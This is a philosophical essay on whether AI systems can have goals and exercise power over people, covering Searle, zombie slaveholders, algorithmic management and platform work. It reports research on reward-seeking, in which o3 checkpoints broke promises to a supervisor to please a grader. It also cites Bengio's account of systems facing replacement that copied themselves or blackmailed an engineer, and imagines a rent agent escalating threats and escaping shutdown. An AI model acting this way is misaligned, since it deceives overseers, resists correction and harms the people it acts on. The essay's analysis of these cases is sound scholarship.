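In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements were unreliable. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. A model that could have reached 18 centimetres by measuring carefully, but reached only 17, would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model that reached 17 would score 1 if 17 was the most it could reach.

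Most of the models fell short of 1. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but carried on after measuring each once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The tests took place in March and April 2025 on models that are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The study does show that one can measure direction separately from ability. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals they had stated in the instructions, so the study doesn't show whether models have goals of their own.

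A model could in principle follow such instructions without representing the outcome. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through a maze towards a marked square. They trained *probes*, small programs designed to recover information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map.

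This is good evidence that the model represents a goal, at least in a simple maze. It is weaker evidence that the representation produces the behaviour, because a probe can recover information that a model isn't using. Arghal and colleagues also found that the stated goal wasn't the only thing that affected the model's moves. They put a useless key in a maze with no locked door and didn't ask the model to collect it. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

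Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a goal that developers had not intended. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to satisfy the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create situations where those aims conflicted.

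Researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, even though keeping the promise interfered with the task.

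| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Other tests used documents about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, on average, than the earlier ones. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

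Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model must represent the grader, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards must guide its behaviour. "Belief" here need only mean stored information that affects what the model does. Their experiment resembles the case of the mouse and the moved cheese, because the late version acted differently when its information about what would earn a reward changed. This is much stronger evidence of a represented goal than a single broken promise would be. OpenAI's developers had not set out to create such a goal.

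The experiment cannot show whether the model follows the grader because it treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. It also covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the results come from unfinished versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released.

Even if nobody intended a model to have a goal, the model didn't necessarily choose it. Reinforcement learning may have favoured attention to graders much as natural selection favoured fungi whose hosts climbed. People's goals also come partly from their genes and upbringing, so a goal can have an outside origin and still be chosen. It seems to matter more whether someone can examine a goal and drop it for reasons of their own, and none of these studies tested for that.

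### Which goals are enough for which kinds of control?

A fixed reference value is enough for a controller to hold one measurable quantity steady by one method. The imagined warehouse system, for example, held a picker at 92 items an hour, slightly below its target of 100. But a picker can easily cheat such a system by scanning the same items twice.

A system that represented the goal of shipping more parcels could detect that scans and shipments no longer matched and try something else, such as random checks. This matters a great deal when controlling people, who, unlike rooms, look for ways around whatever is controlling them. A slaveholder had to anticipate escapes. Walls can hold prisoners without anticipating anything, but only until someone thinks of a way over. Lasting control over resourceful people therefore probably requires represented goals and some ability to predict, which the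 cat has and the amoeba lacks. The maze and the o3 experiments suggest that trained machines can have represented goals, though neither shows a machine controlling anyone.

A controller that chooses its own goal can also decide what the control is for. The warehouse system cannot decide to change its target to 110 items an hour, but a manager can. Chin and colleagues mean this kind of choice when they require a controller to decide what to aim for. The philosopher John Searle denied that machines have motives at all. If he was right, someone or something else has to supply the system's aim, but the picker still has to keep up with the target.

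A system with no direction of any kind does not control people, however capable it is. Suppose the warehouse system could cut wages, lock doors and dismiss people, but decided at random whether to do so. It would affect the pickers a great deal, and they would have good reason to fear it. But slow pickers would fare no worse than fast ones, so the system would not be holding them to a pace or to anything else. They could only prepare for its decisions as people prepare for storms, by saving money and hoping to be lucky.

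## Does a controller need to be conscious?

The late version of o3 changed its behaviour to suit what it had learned about its grader, and the researchers could measure the change without asking whether the model felt anything. John Searle thought that feeling mattered a great deal. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that far more capable machines might treat people as resources or competitors. Searle replied in a 2014 review that a computer could not set out to destroy anyone, because it could not want anything.

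### Searle's argument

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the central passages of Searle's review. His argument runs:

1. A computer that turned on people by itself would need a real motive for doing so.
2. Nothing can have a real motive unless it is conscious.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
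4. So computers that turn on people by themselves are not a real danger.

Searle thought computers could be dangerous, and found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. He also accepted that a computer could fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire.

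The third step rests on a thought experiment from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. When people outside pass in more Chinese characters, he uses the rules to match them by shape and passes other characters back. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. He argues that a computer has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

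Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

Even if Searle was right about this, his argument was about programs, and he didn't think that only living tissue could be conscious. According to *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he compared the brain with the heart in his review. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, and it needs no muscle tissue. An artificial brain made of other materials might likewise be conscious if it duplicated whatever the brain does to produce consciousness. Such a machine could have real motives, so by Searle's reasoning it could turn on people.

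Searle also needed to show that the Chinese room argument applies to motives in every possible computer. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion begun by Forumite (2022), one participant complained that Searle defended this in the review by comparing human thought with a laptop's spell-checker. The two are very different, but we learn little from the comparison about programs that are much less like spell-checkers.

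### Desires that nobody feels

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the Chinese room shows what Searle wanted it to show, but he accepts it for the sake of argument. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he points out that the thought experiment is about inner experience, not outward behaviour. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate everything a human brain makes a person do.

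Suppose someone builds such a duplicate of a particular woman. If Searle is right, it has no beliefs or desires. But since it behaves as she does, it must have internal states that affect its behavior the way her beliefs and desires affect hers. Häggström calls these states *z-beliefs* and *z-desires* ("z" for "zombie"). When the woman forms a new desire, such as wanting Manchester United to win the league, the duplicate can form the matching z-desire. She could also come to want to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that the duplicate could form that z-desire too or take back his admission that such a duplicate is possible.

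Häggström's second example is a chess program rather than a copied brain. The program looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position. It adjusts the many numbers behind these scores by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. In certain positions, it may come to give a high score to having both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire to double its rooks, and its opponent has to deal with them whether or not the program really desires to put them there.

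Häggström also uses Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine predicts that people will try to stop it, so it forms a z-desire to get rid of them. If a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks without supervision, Häggström sees no reason why a lack of consciousness would prevent this machine from forming one about people.

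The chess example shows that a state without experience can select actions, and that such a state can arise without anyone planning it. It doesn't show that a capable machine would develop a z-desire to harm people. That depends on how people train the machine and what it can do.

Searle gave a possible answer in his 1980 paper. He wrote that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because tools are extensions of their users' purposes, and that such talk is only a metaphor. This seems right about the thermostat, whose owner wanted a warm room. It is less convincing about the rooks, because the programmers wanted the program to win and may never have thought about the c-file.

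He also denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had really played chess, since it was not conscious of playing. In response, MIRI imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that may crush them. This person needs to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, more urgently than whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

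Searle's argument therefore depends on two meanings of "real motive", neither of which makes both steps true. If a real motive is one that somebody feels, the second step is true by definition, but the first is false, because an unfelt state can also steer a machine towards an outcome that harms people. If a real motive is whatever steers behaviour towards an outcome, the first step is more plausible, but the chess program is a counterexample to the second.

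The first step looks stronger than it is because it is framed in terms of malice. Searle wrote, fairly, that anyone worried about a *maliciously* motivated machine should care whether the malice is real. But Bostrom's machine gets rid of people because they are in its way, and his book stated that its definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness. MIRI notes that Searle did not mention this passage.

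### Is behaviour enough?

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle as saying that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that consciousness is irrelevant to it. This is slightly unfair, because Searle was describing what it would take to build an artificial brain. Someone with that aim should care about more than behaviour, but Hibbard's point holds for anyone who has to live with the machine.

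In one of Hibbard's examples, a machine that acts to win people's approval could either serve them well or change them so that they approve more easily. It would not need to dislike them or feel pleased when it succeeded. If it also changed its methods whenever their approval fell, it would be controlling their attitudes in the sense that it corrected departures from a target.

Harmful behaviour does not always amount to control, though. MIRI describes how faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unwanted decisions in 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice, but it also wasn't compelling anyone at the firm to do anything.

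The philosopher David Chalmers made a more general version of Hibbard's point in a passage quoted in the Forumite discussion. He proposed measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour when asking what very capable machines might do. He argued that a machine whose outputs are those of a superintelligent being will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

Luciano Floridi took this view even though he agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think. Searle had reviewed Floridi's book alongside Bostrom's, and Floridi complained about the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He described many digital systems as no cleverer than a toaster, but he thought the urgent question was what people's surroundings were enabling these systems to do. For example, a barrier that reads number plates does not need to understand cars if people have put a readable plate on every car.

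Consciousness could still matter indirectly, but VanRullen (2025) argues in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that a machine's intelligence makes it a threat to humanity and that its consciousness, by itself, does not. He imagines adding consciousness to an unintelligent machine without changing anything else. The machine would be just as unintelligent as before and no more dangerous. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines analysing a program and finding that it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change that prediction.

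VanRullen allows for two exceptions. One is that some abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, may turn out to require consciousness, in which case only conscious machines could become capable enough to threaten humanity. Engineers would then have learned something about how to build capable machines, as they did when they learned that aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. But control would still not require consciousness by definition, and simple controllers like the warehouse system would work without it.

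The other exception is empathy, since a machine that could feel might share people's pain and so avoid causing it. VanRullen says only that this is conceivable, and the history of slavery is a reason for caution. Slaveholders were conscious and could often see and hear the suffering they caused, but many kept causing it all their lives.

### A slaveholder with no experience

Imagine a slaveholder who is a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly as a person would but has no conscious experience. He buys a woman and her children at an auction. He decides when she works, has her whipped when she runs away, and sells her eldest son to pay a debt. When she begs him not to sell the next child, he shouts at her, then hesitates and puts off the sale, just as a conscious slaveholder of the same temperament would.

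It is hard to find a freedom this woman has that the slave of a human master lacks. She can't leave, and she can't keep her children. If she slows down, he notices and has the overseer press her harder, so he passes Powers's test for control. Nothing obliges him to consider her interests, and she has to watch her words in case he turns against her. Patterson's description of slavery also fits her, because the law does not uphold her family ties and violence keeps her where she is.

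Suppose a doctor secretly tells an enslaved woman that her master feels nothing. She has no new way to escape. She also can't begin to treat him as Rousseau's child treats a wall, because pleading with him, unlike pleading with a wall, sometimes works. She will do best to keep guessing at his moods and plans, although he has no moods in the sense of feelings.

We can retell the story without the words "command" and "punish", since one might object that only a conscious being can really do either, and that the story therefore takes its conclusion for granted. He makes certain sounds, and if she doesn't act in a certain way afterwards, other people whip her. She has exactly the same choices under this description.

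A more basic objection is that zombies are impossible, because anything that behaved exactly like a person would have to be conscious. If so, nothing could hold slaves exactly as a human does without being conscious. But this would not show that machines cannot enslave people, because a machine that behaved exactly like a human slaveholder would also be conscious.

Even if the story doesn't leave out the slave's freedom, it may leave out something else that matters about slavery, most likely blame. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva, 2019) discusses an argument by the philosopher Neil Levy that zombies could be morally responsible. Levy reasons that zombies can do everything people can, including deliberating and controlling their own actions, and that since those abilities are enough to make people responsible, they should be enough for zombies too.

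Madva replies that this assumes what Levy needs to prove. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Madva ties responsibility to emotions such as gratitude and resentment, which partly consist in how they feel. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive someone, but it feels no rage, and it has no good or ill will for others to appreciate or resent. Madva finds it absurd to wholeheartedly blame a being that we know cannot feel anything in response, though we could still scold it in the hope that it would behave better.

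In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) accepts that zombies could threaten people, betray them and violate their rights, but argues that they would not be moral agents. In Véliz's view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, so a zombie could not grasp why hurting people is wrong. Véliz thinks today's algorithms resemble zombies in this way, and concludes that someone else has to take responsibility for what they do.

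If Madva and Véliz are right, the woman can hate what happens to her and blame the conscious people who sold her and wrote the laws, but she has no one in the house to blame. If Levy is right, she can blame her master too. They disagree seriously about what she may fairly think of him, but she is equally unable to leave on either view. Véliz points out that a hurricane can also do great harm without being an agent. Unlike a hurricane, however, the slaveholder would send men after her if she hid.

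Véliz also denies that anyone can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, since people can only program it one way or another. That describes a fixed scoring formula better than a chatbot, which may change its answer when a user argues with it. Véliz could reply that the chatbot does not care about the argument, and so is not responding to it as a reason. The same would be true of the zombie who put off selling the child, but the mother would still have her child for longer.

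A zombie master would also lack malice. A human master who enjoys his slave's pain wrongs her in a way that the zombie can't. But a master does not have to be malicious to hold slaves. Some slaveholders cared mainly about the price of sugar or cotton, and the kindly master in Roman republican thought wished his slave well. So a machine's lack of malice does not show that it isn't a master.

The last difference concerns recognition. Hegel's master wanted another person to recognise him as independent. The zombie may demand deference just as fiercely, but he gets no satisfaction from it, and the woman lives under someone who has never been aware of her. If he freed her and said he was sorry, she could use the freedom but would have reason to doubt that she had received an apology. His lack of consciousness would have less effect on her dishonour, which depends on how a whole society treats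 her, because her conscious neighbours would still look down on her.

### Companies and states

Companies and states are real examples of agents that may lack experience. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. It can have aims and act on them in light of its views about the world. A company may aim to open a factory, learn that the site floods and choose another, but few people think the company feels disappointed.

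One could say that "the company decided" is just shorthand for what its directors decided. List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's rule is to dismiss a worker who has missed a target and has no good excuse. Three directors consider a case:

| | Missed the target? | Lacked a good excuse? | Dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
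| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. Two of the three directors think the worker missed the target, and two think there was no excuse. Under the rule, those two views together require dismissal, but two of the three directors oppose it. If the board votes on the two grounds and then applies the rule, it will dismiss a worker whom most of its members would have kept. To keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject.

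However, groups are made of conscious people. Someone has to read the worker's file, cast each vote and send the letter, and if everyone at the company lost consciousness, the company would stop controlling anything. Companies therefore show that a controller need not itself be conscious, even if its parts are, but they do not show that control could exist in a world without consciousness.

It is also unclear how much the company's control over its workers depends on its parts being conscious. The director must notice that the figure in the file is below the target, but a program can compare the two numbers without consciously noticing anything. A program could also apply the dismissal rule. If the company replaced its staff with software one task at a time, and the software did each task the same way, the workers would remain under the same pressure. The difficult cases are tasks that software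 can't do as people do them. If consciousness explains why it can't, VanRullen's first exception would apply.

### Goals that people are not aware of

*The Unconscious Will* (2010), by Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts, reviews research on whether people can pursue a goal without being aware of it. In one experiment, Aarts, Custers and a colleague flashed words about physical exertion on a screen too briefly for participants to notice. Participants who saw positive words in plain view alongside these later squeezed a handgrip with more effort than the others. Custers and Aarts concluded that linking the idea of an action to something pleasant can motivate people to do it without their knowing why.

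This work belongs to research on *priming*, in which a small cue supposedly changes what people do next. Several well-known priming results have since failed to replicate. In one famous study, students who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012, using automatic sensors to time the walkers, and found no such effect, though they could produce one when the experimenters expected people to walk slowly. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce a finding closer to Custers and Aarts's subject, that reading words about achievement made people do better on a later task.

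These failures don't refute the handgrip experiment, which used a different method, but they are a good reason not to rely heavily on it. Even if every priming study had succeeded, together they would show at most that a conscious person can pursue a goal without being conscious of that goal. Searle could have accepted this. He thought it made no sense to speak of someone unconsciously following rules that could never become conscious, but a person could become conscious of a motive they had overlooked.

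Everyday movement is firmer evidence for the modest claim that conscious people control much without attending to it. They can keep a glass of water steady without thinking about their muscles. But this does not show whether they could have reached for the glass without being conscious.

### The dispute today

Many philosophers now treat whether AI systems have beliefs and desires as a separate question from whether they are conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people's ordinary way of talking gives some reason to credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, as long as these words don't carry heavy assumptions about the nature of mind. It holds that further evidence could overturn this reason, and it advises more caution about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look instead for internal representations and dispositions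 to act. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Like Häggström's "z", the "quasi" lets people discuss what a system will do before they agree on whether it has a mind.

In an interview with the World Economic Forum at Davos, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described experiments in which AI systems that were about to be replaced tried to copy themselves to other computers or to blackmail the engineer responsible. When the interviewer asked whether this suggested some kind of consciousness, Bengio said it was enough to understand that the systems have goals. He saw no need to invoke consciousness, because the concept is unclear and scientists don't know how to test for it well.

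He offered two explanations for the behaviour. The systems learn by imitating human writing, so they may pick up human drives, including the drive to survive. They may also try to keep running because they cannot finish a task once they are shut down. Neither explanation requires the system to be afraid. The second would also apply to the chess program if it could predict a shutdown and act to prevent it.

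In January 2026 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum called consciousness a red herring in debates about AI safety and stressed how human design shapes these systems' behavior. Bengio agrees that consciousness is the wrong thing to look for, but he worries about goals that developers did not put in. Dignum's emphasis is a useful reminder that developers chose to train the systems and chose how to do it. Both can be right, since the people who trained o3 designed the process and still got a tendency they had not intended.

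Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are closer to Searle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they deny that a machine can have a will. They argue that the human mind is a complex system that no mathematical model can reproduce, and that computers can only run such models. But a machine could fail to reproduce the human mind and still control people by other means, as an aeroplane flies without reproducing a bird. To show that machines will never rule, they also need to show that ruling requires a human-like will, and the zombie slaveholder seems to rule without one. They also doubt that machines can acquire the abilities needed to rule, but we can check that by observing what machines can do.

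In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman agreed with Searle that computers have no psychology. But he thought the greater danger was already present, because people often behave as though computers believe and desire things. A man may follow a program's recommendation because he believes the program knows him and wants the best for him, and this belief affects what he does even though it is false.

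## Who is in control when people follow a programmed system?

A man may be wrong to think that a program wants the best for him, but something determined what it recommended. It could have been the people who built the program, the company that runs it, or a process inside it that none of them understands. LaBossiere said that the computers in the warehouse act for Amazon's owners. It is plausible that a program acts for its owners when it follows written rules, but less so when it learned its own methods or nobody is watching it.

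### Lazar's test

Lazar uses the name *automatic authorities* for computer systems that people use to exercise power over others, by substantially determining what they can know, what they can have and what their options are. Sometimes the system itself may have power. Roughly, a system very likely has power over someone if:

1. it can substantially affect that person;
2. it could do otherwise; and
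3. it is not under the effective control of some other agent.

If the people who designed or deployed the system control it effectively, they have the power and the system is only their tool. This will often be true of a program that applies rules its designers wrote. Lazar thinks this may change when a system has learned its own methods and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to control it effectively. The conditions for having power differ from those for being a moral agent or conscious. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

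The second condition is hard to define. If "could do otherwise" only means having more than one possible output, a traffic light meets the condition. If it means being able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps no computer meets it, and perhaps no person does either. It is more useful to read the phrase as meaning that the outcome depends on how the system assesses the situation. A program that scores each prisoner for parole would then meet the condition, while a speed bump would not. But a system that dismissed workers at random would not meet it either, even though those workers could reasonably say that it had power over them.

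The third condition seems too strict. An overseer who drove slaves to meet the owner's quota was under orders himself, but he still had power over them. One could fairly reply that the owner controlled the overseer's general conduct but not which slave he whipped on a particular afternoon. But then we have to judge effective control one decision at a time.

A chatbot, too, can be a tool in one conversation and have power of its own in the next. Lazar observes that when a model refuses requests that break its maker's rules, the maker is using the model to govern users. If a chatbot refuses to produce a picture of a celebrity, for example, the company made that decision. But if it advises a woman to leave her husband, probably nobody at the company chose the advice.

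"Effective control" also doesn't distinguish between stopping a system and steering it. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake but can't take the train to another town, and will pull the brake only if they know something is wrong. A company could even avoid having effective control by never checking what its system does, and it would be strange if this neglect excused the company.

### The alarm clock and the warehouse

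An ordinary alarm clock fails the second condition because it makes the same noise every morning. The clock that gets louder until its owner steps on a mat controls when the owner gets up, but it is still the owner's tool, because the owner chose the time and can change it or take out the batteries. If an employer sets the same clock in a workers' dormitory and fines anyone who stays in bed, the clock becomes the employer's tool, although nothing inside it has changed.

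A warehouse scheduling system sets each picker's hours, tasks and pace. It affects pickers a great deal, and its decisions vary with the orders and each picker's record. A picker can slow down or quit but can't change the target pace. A supervisor may be able to override particular decisions, engineers can rewrite the program, and executives can scrap it. In the earlier example of work pace, a manager could raise the target by entering a new number. By Lazar's test, such a system is normally the company's tool.

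In 2019 The Verge reported on a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system. The letter doesn't show how often they did so, but if Amazon was right, a person could have stopped each of these dismissals.

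Supervisors can't check every decision a system makes. If it makes 20,000 in an eight-hour shift and three managers each review one a minute, they will get through 1,440, or about 7%. The other 93% can still be under their control, just as a householder controls the heating without approving each click of the thermostat. Managers can steer a system by its targets and its results, provided that problems show up in the results. If the system met its target by always giving the heaviest work to the same few people, the daily totals might look excellent. The managers could stop this as soon as they knew about it, but until then they would have no effective control over it.

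The name "algo-bosses" for programs that manage workers in this way comes from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses them as a possible modern counterpart to traditional mastery, but without a master. Republican theorists usually reply that people dominate others through systems, which are sources of power but don't hold it.

This reply is convincing in the warehouse case, because someone chose to let the program generate its own standards and could impose a fixed limit tomorrow. It would be weaker if the company no longer had anyone who knew how to run the warehouse without the program. Its executives could then stop the program only by stopping the business, so they would depend on it much as the translation company depended on its supplier.

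### What do platform workers report?

People who deliver food or drive passengers through an app may never meet a supervisor. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. Workers can lose their income overnight if the app deactivates their accounts. The practice has spread to cleaning, care work and translation, and about 43 million people in the European Union now work through apps.

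In a November 2026 report by the EU agency Eurofound, more than 40% of platform workers reported invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and "gamification" of their tasks with game features such as points and levels. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) summarised the report.

Human Rights Watch collected other findings in *EU* (2026). In its own research, covering the United States and a dozen other countries, workers said they spent 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. More than 1,000 food couriers surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden found that German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year on the job.

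The figures don't show how much the algorithms contributed to these bad conditions. A human dispatcher with too many riders and too few orders might pay just as little, and new riders may crash more because they are inexperienced. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe work. Their accounts are more direct evidence of control, since ratings and bonuses depend on what the worker does. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar workers with and without these incentives.

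Workers sometimes resist by feeding the system false information. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were turning off their apps at the same time. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers turned their apps back on to collect the higher pay. For a few minutes they controlled the system's prices by changing the information it received. But they had to act together, and they could not change the pricing rule, which the companies' engineers could rewrite to stop the trick from working.

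### A social media feed

Engineers at a social media company choose a goal for the feed, such as increasing the time users spend on the app, and a learning process finds the posts that achieve it. Nobody at the company decides that a particular user should see a video of a dog at 9.04. The makers of a feed are therefore more likely to lose control of its individual decisions than the makers of a simple scheduling program.

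Most of these decisions hardly affect anyone, but Lazar points out that a small influence on very many people can add up to a lot of power. In an evenly split electorate of 10 million, changing one vote in every thousand would move 10,000 votes and produce a margin of 20,000.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, cites evidence on whether companies control their feeds effectively. In research that Facebook facilitated, researchers changed how positive or negative people's feeds were, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. So the company could steer the feed and, to some extent, its users. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's attempts to limit inflammatory posts had spread them further. But it also reported that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected proposals that might have limited such posts, because he feared the changes would hurt profits.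 He could have changed what the feed did, even if he could not have predicted every result.

Users have less say. They can mark posts as "Not Interested", and Apple lets them ask apps not to track them, but they can't choose what the feed aims for, so the company holds the broad power over them. The case for saying that the feed itself has power is stronger when it follows patterns that nobody at the company knows about. It might learn, for example, to show more and more dieting videos to a girl who lingers over them. Once the engineers discover this, leaving it in place becomes the company's decision.

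### An AI agent left alone for days

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that can use tools such as email and payment software to carry out a long task. Imagine that a property company tells one on Friday evening to reduce unpaid rent, and nobody checks on it until Tuesday morning. The agent can write to tenants, agree payment plans, add late fees and refer debts to a collection firm. By Saturday night, its records show that tenants pay sooner when it mentions the collection firm. It starts threatening more tenants with debt collection and refusing payment plans it would have accepted on Friday.

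The agent can affect the tenants substantially, and it had other ways to pursue the rent. The company's staff could stop it by closing its account, but they don't know they have a reason to. The firm that built the model could cut off access too, though it has probably never heard of these tenants. A tenant can argue with the agent and may persuade it. By Lazar's test, the agent very likely has power over the tenants that weekend.

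The agent has this power only because the company gave it authority to add fees and call in collectors. The company could have capped the fees, required a person to approve each referral, or had someone read a few of the letters on Saturday. If it had left a human employee in charge, we would say both that she had power over the tenants and that the company was answerable for how she used it. We can say the same about the agent, so the system and the people behind it can both have power.

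The comparison with an employee becomes less reassuring if the company can't take the authority back. In the experiments Bengio described, AI systems that were about to be replaced tried to copy themselves to other computers. If the rent agent managed this and kept its access to the tenants' accounts, closing its original account would not protect the tenants. The company would still be to blame for putting the agent in charge, but it could no longer grant the tenants leniency.

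### The power of makers and owners

Somebody built each of these systems, and somebody usually chose to use it on other people. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that these developers and deployers dominate the people their systems affect. In one example, managers and programmers shape the software that a bank uses to compare new loan applications with earlier ones, and the applicant needs the bank's approval to get the loan. Maas draws on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that a person has power over anyone who needs their action to reach a goal. This is close to Emerson's view that power comes from dependence.

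For Maas, this power becomes domination partly because developers and deployers, not applicants, make the important decisions. It is also hard to explain why a learned system produced a particular result, so a rejected applicant may not know what to challenge. Legal and economic arrangements make it harder still to hold anyone to account. The domination is less serious for someone who can apply to several banks, or who wants spare cash rather than needing a house.

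Greater openness would not be enough because, as Maas points out, a dictator can be open about how he rules. Inviting the public to help design a system doesn't solve the problem either if the company can choose whom to invite and then ignore them.

One objection is that so many people help to make a system that none of them has much power over those it affects. Maas answers that they exercise power together. This is convincing for the staff of one bank, who belong to an organised group, but less convincing if the bank bought the software from a second firm, which trained it on data from a third. List and Pettit would not automatically count three separate firms as a single agent. Each firm could then tell the applicant that somebody else was responsible. A law could deal with this by making one of the firms answer for the result, whoever caused it.

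Maas is less clear about whether the software itself dominates anyone. The dissertation calls it a "short-hand" to describe technology as an agent that dominates, because people develop and use the technology. But Maas accepts in a footnote that an algorithmic system can be an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with, which is also true of an automatic door. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) goes further and places the arbitrary power relation "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". It also attributes the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach that lets companies release systems without effective regulation. If so, legislators could change the situation even when users and engineers can't.

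Hamilton also uses Pettit's account of domination, applying it to advertising and feeds. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements for rings won't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what the advertising system might do, as a slave might flatter a master.

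The example of an advertisement that spoils a proposal is weaker than it looks, because the interference seems accidental. Nobody was trying to spoil the proposal, and Hamilton accepts that accidental interference is not unjust, as when one passenger happens to take another's favourite seat on a train. But the company deliberately follows the man from one device to another, and he has little say in it.

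People can delete their accounts, but Hamilton doubts that this gives them much power. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, even for work. Someone who leaves social media still lives under politicians its users helped elect. The point about Google depends on the service, since many people could give up a particular app more easily than email. The point about elections is stronger, because no individual can escape their results by leaving social media.

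Ownership matters even if the program stays the same. American politicians feared that the Chinese company ByteDance might promote or hide content on TikTok to harm the United States, so they passed a law to force a sale. A new owner could keep every line of the code, so the sale would make sense only if much of the power lay with whoever could change the code later, as Hamilton and Maas would lead us to expect.

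### Whom does the law hold responsible?

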